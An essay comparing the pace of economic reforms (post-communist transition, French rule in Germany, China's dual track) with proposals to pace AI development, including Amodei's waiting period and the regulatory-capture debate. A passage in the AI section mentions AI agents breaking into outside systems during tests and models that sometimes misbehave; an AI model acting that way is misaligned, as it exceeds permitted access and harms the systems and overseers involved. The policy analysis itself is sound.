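In 1992 the economists Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny described what happens when a state frees part of an economy but doesn't enforce deliveries to the rest. Suppose a steel mill may now sell to anyone, but the law still stops a state factory from paying more than 50 yuan a tonne. A private workshop that can make only 60 yuan's worth of goods from a tonne offers 55, and the mill accepts. The factory would have made goods worth 150 yuan from that steel, so each diverted tonne costs the economy 90 yuan. Prices can't direct the steel to its most valuable use because the factory isn't free to outbid the workshop.

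Murphy and his colleagues thought this helped explain why Soviet output fell after the government let firms trade privately and relaxed its control over deliveries. China, they argued, avoided the problem because it enforced its quotas. Their paper is a standard argument for speed, but they agree with Lau, Qian and Roland that the state's ability to enforce the old rules matters most. A state that still has this ability can safely add a market gradually, but otherwise it may do better to free all buyers at once.

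In 1998, the political scientist Joel Hellman compared post-communist countries and concluded that the early winners from reform did more damage to it than the losers. Economists had expected reform to fail because people who lost their jobs or savings would vote it down. In the spring of 1992, Russia's official oil price was about 1% of the world price, so anyone with an export licence could make a fortune. These exporters had good reason to support the reform that let them export and to oppose the one that would free the domestic price. Managers who had taken over state firms and bankers with privileged access to cheap credit were in a similar position.

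Hellman also found that reform went further in countries where governments changed often and had to share power in coalitions. This contradicted the common advice to protect reformers from voters. But the correlation is based on a small number of countries, and those with the most competitive politics were often also closest to Western Europe.

His argument shows that the advice to build support in stages is incomplete, because early winners will support the second stage only if they also gain from it. Chinese farmers who sold surplus grain had reason to want more markets, while Russian exporters profited from a gap between two prices that the next reform would close.

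### French rule in Germany

If winners and losers can both block gradual reform, the alternative is reform imposed by someone powerful enough to override them. French armies did this in parts of Germany after 1792. They abolished serfdom and feudal dues, ended the guilds' control over who could practise a trade, and made people equal before the law. The French ruled some territories for almost twenty years and others not at all.

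Daron Acemoglu, Davide Cantoni, Simon Johnson and James Robinson used this difference in *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (2011) to compare 19 German territories between 1700 and 1900. Because nobody recorded national income for most of that period, they measured prosperity by the share of people living in towns. The places the French later ruled had not been growing faster than the others before the invasion. By 1900, nineteen years of French rule was associated with an urban share of the population about nine percentage points higher than otherwise expected.

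The French might have picked places that were about to prosper anyway, but Acemoglu and his colleagues reply that France chose territory for military reasons, such as a defensible border on the Rhine. The economic historian Michael Kopsidis and the economist Daniel Bromley object that the study misdates some reforms and credits France with others that Prussia made for its own reasons. They think coal explains more of the later growth. The coal argument is somewhat persuasive because some areas that France ruled for nearly twenty years, such as those around Aachen and Saarbrücken, also had coal.

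The study is evidence against the strongest reading of Burke, which predicts lasting harm from such an abrupt break. But the benefits appeared mainly after 1850, so most adults who lived through the invasion never saw them, and urbanisation figures don't measure the harm done by the wars. French administrators also had a relatively simple task, because ending a guild's monopoly requires much less knowledge than designing a banking system or a health service to replace one that has gone.

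### After communism

The collapse of communism looks like a better test, because more than two dozen countries reformed at different speeds at about the same time. Poland freed most prices on 1 January 1990, and by 1996 its output had recovered to the 1989 level. Russia freed most prices two years later, and by 1998 its output had fallen by about 40%. Uzbekistan reformed little and lost less output than most former Soviet republics, so these three cases don't show that either faster or slower reform is consistently better.

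Starting conditions explain part of the difference. Poland had private farms, traded with Western Europe and had lived under communism for only four decades. Russia had whole towns built around one factory, and many of these factories made things that nobody would buy at market prices. In China, about 70% of workers were in farming in 1978, compared with about 14% in Russia in the mid-1980s. China could therefore grow new industries by moving people out of farming, while Russia had to shrink old industries first, and copying China's policies would not have given it a similar supply of farm workers.

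Cause and effect can also run the other way, because a government whose economy is collapsing may slow its reforms. Berta Heybey and Peter Murrell allowed for this in a 1999 study of the first four years of transition. They found that starting conditions mattered a great deal, but found no clear effect of the speed of liberalisation on growth.

The dispute over whether rapid privatisation caused deaths is harsher. Life expectancy among Russian men fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994. In a 2009 *Lancet* article, David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee compared death rates among working-age men across post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. They defined mass privatisation as transferring at least a quarter of large state firms to private owners within two years, through vouchers or giveaways. It was associated with a 12.8% rise in death rates, and the link was weaker where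 more people belonged to churches, unions or other organisations. Stuckler and his colleagues suggested that men died because they lost their jobs, along with the clinics and other services that Soviet firms had provided.

The economists John Earle and Scott Gehlbach challenged this in the same journal. They found that the link disappeared after modest changes to the analysis, such as correcting the measure of privatisation, allowing time for it to affect health, or adjusting for each country's own trend in death rates. They also found no sign that Russian regions with more privatisation had more deaths in the early 1990s, and little evidence that privatisation raised unemployment. Alcohol is another possible cause. Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against drinking had reduced deaths in the mid-1980s, and some of the later rise may have been deaths the campaign had only postponed.

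A 2017 study of Russian industrial towns made a fairer comparison. Aytalina Azarova and colleagues, including King, Stuckler and McKee, interviewed residents about their relatives and found that working-age men's death rates in the 1990s were about 13% higher in towns that privatised quickly than in towns that privatised slowly. Comparing towns within one country removes many differences in starting conditions, though officials may still have privatised certain kinds of town first. It is reasonable to suspect that rapid privatisation killed some people, but the evidence doesn't justify blaming it for most of the mortality crisis.

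Labelling whole countries "fast" or "slow" also hides what happened within them. Poland freed prices almost overnight but took years to privatise its large firms. China is the usual example of gradual reform, yet nearly all its farming households moved from collective to family farming between 1979 and 1983. Stark found that Hungarian managers spread their firms' assets across several kinds of company regardless of the official timetable. It is more useful to decide which reforms to hurry and which to stage.

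### Who could set the pace of AI?

Economists' models of reform have a government that chooses the speed, but AI involves several companies, at least two rival states and more than a billion users. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all said that AI was moving too fast, but they continued to build it. *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026) reports that the White House's science adviser told companies they were free to stop if they thought their products were dangerous.

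That advice overlooks their reason for not stopping, which is that a company that slows down alone falls behind. An agreement among companies to slow down together raises legal problems, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He wants one now because today's models can act by themselves and sometimes misbehave, so researchers could use an extra year or two to study them. His reasoning matches Dewatripont and Roland's model, in which waiting is worthwhile only if people learn something from it.

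*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a possible law but still rejects a complete pause. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run. Independent evaluators would work inside companies with roughly the access employees have, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security.

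The most specific proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve the next one. This is meant to keep AI from building its own successors faster than people can understand them. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

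Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Research would continue during the wait because companies would keep using their previous model, which is only slightly weaker. The AI Futures Project, which built the model of AI progress, reports similar results in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), where a wait of 60 to 90 days delays AI that could do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI speeds up research, but they are well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

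Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, for whom slowing down is not enough. If the danger is like a cliff, the option of turning back is worthless, because there is no recovering from the first bad outcome. If it is more like a series of worsening accidents, a slower pace leaves time to learn from each one. Companies did learn from the incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems during tests. That is some evidence that the danger is more like a series of accidents, but it doesn't rule out a cliff later.

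### The "regulatory capture" objection

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. He argues that big companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many small firms that build custom models can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a company with $20 million would spend all its revenue.

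The proposal mostly avoids this problem. Parekh (2026) notes in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A firm that adapts a small model for hospitals would not need resident evaluators. But the objection still applies to a well-funded newcomer about to catch up, and legislators could lower the threshold later.

Hellman's account of early winners supports a stronger version of the objection. Those winners supported reform only as far as it suited them and opposed the rest. AI companies that already have the strongest models could likewise gain from rules that slow their competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and doubts that the industry should police itself. But Karpf wants regulation, so he reaches the opposite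 conclusion from Sacks. If companies have too much influence over the rules, voters and legislatures need more. Hellman's evidence gives some reason to think that political competition helps.

Sacks would rely on companies to slow themselves and on courts to make them pay for harm, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Under liability, no official has to choose a pace. But liability works less well when the harm is too large for any company to pay for, because a firm can't lose more than it has. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, according to a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He would also let states pass stricter laws than the federal one, which suggests he isn't only seeking convenient rules.

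Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed none of this. One reason may be that people use "pacing" to mean very different things. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) defines it as choosing how fast AI develops, which would include speeding up when security and institutions are ready. Leicht thinks nobody has worked out how to do this.

### What to stage and what to change together

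The case for stages carries over best to the use of AI in particular jobs. A state can let software renew prescriptions for a year, see what happens, and stop if it goes badly. Stopping gets harder as clinics dismiss staff and young people stop training for the work, so the state has to protect its ability to turn back, for instance by keeping enough doctors in practice to take over again. A company can't take back a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) once the public has downloaded them, so it should release them with the caution Burke recommended for demolishing old institutions.

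A government could also take a dual-track approach, guaranteeing patients the human care they already receive at the price they already pay, and letting AI clinics compete for everything beyond it. China's experience shows that the government must enforce the guarantee after the new clinics become more profitable, when doctors have the most reason to leave the old system. The guarantee protects patients much better than it protects doctors' jobs.

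Murphy and his colleagues' warning applies where old and new providers follow different rules. If a law firm must check every document and a chatbot company doesn't have to, clients may move to the chatbot even when the firm's advice is worth more to them, just as the steel went to buyers with fewer obligations. In such cases, the obligations on both should change at the same time.

Rules for frontier companies look more like Sweden's roads. If only one company accepts outside evaluators, it bears the cost and publishes embarrassing incidents while its rivals can keep theirs quiet. If the law makes all of them start on the same day, none is at a disadvantage. But no legislature covers both the United States and China, where critics have called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

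Slowing AI development is only one way to give institutions time. Kapoor and colleagues accept that it can give them valuable time, but think it receives too much attention. They group some of the industry's strongest critics with many of its chief executives, because both expect society's future to depend almost entirely on how capable the models become. They want more work on the courts, professions and agencies that will have to deal with AI at whatever speed it arrives, and on society's ability to recover from harm.

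Like Burke, they regard existing institutions as an important source of stability in a turbulent period. But they also want serious reform, unlike many who quote him, and they criticise people who protect the status quo for its own sake. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI, which do little for people who can't afford a human lawyer.

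This approach has the large advantage of needing no agreement between rival companies or states. Its weakness is that slow institutions would have to reform themselves quickly. If officials treat every slow step as an obstacle, they could also remove the human involvement that makes an institution accountable. Dewatripont and Roland's model gives some guidance here. A legislature could first lift a ban on AI legal advice for small debts, check whether people wrongly won or lost cases, and restore the ban if the results were bad. Abolishing the right to a human judge would be much harder to reverse, especially once few human judges were left.
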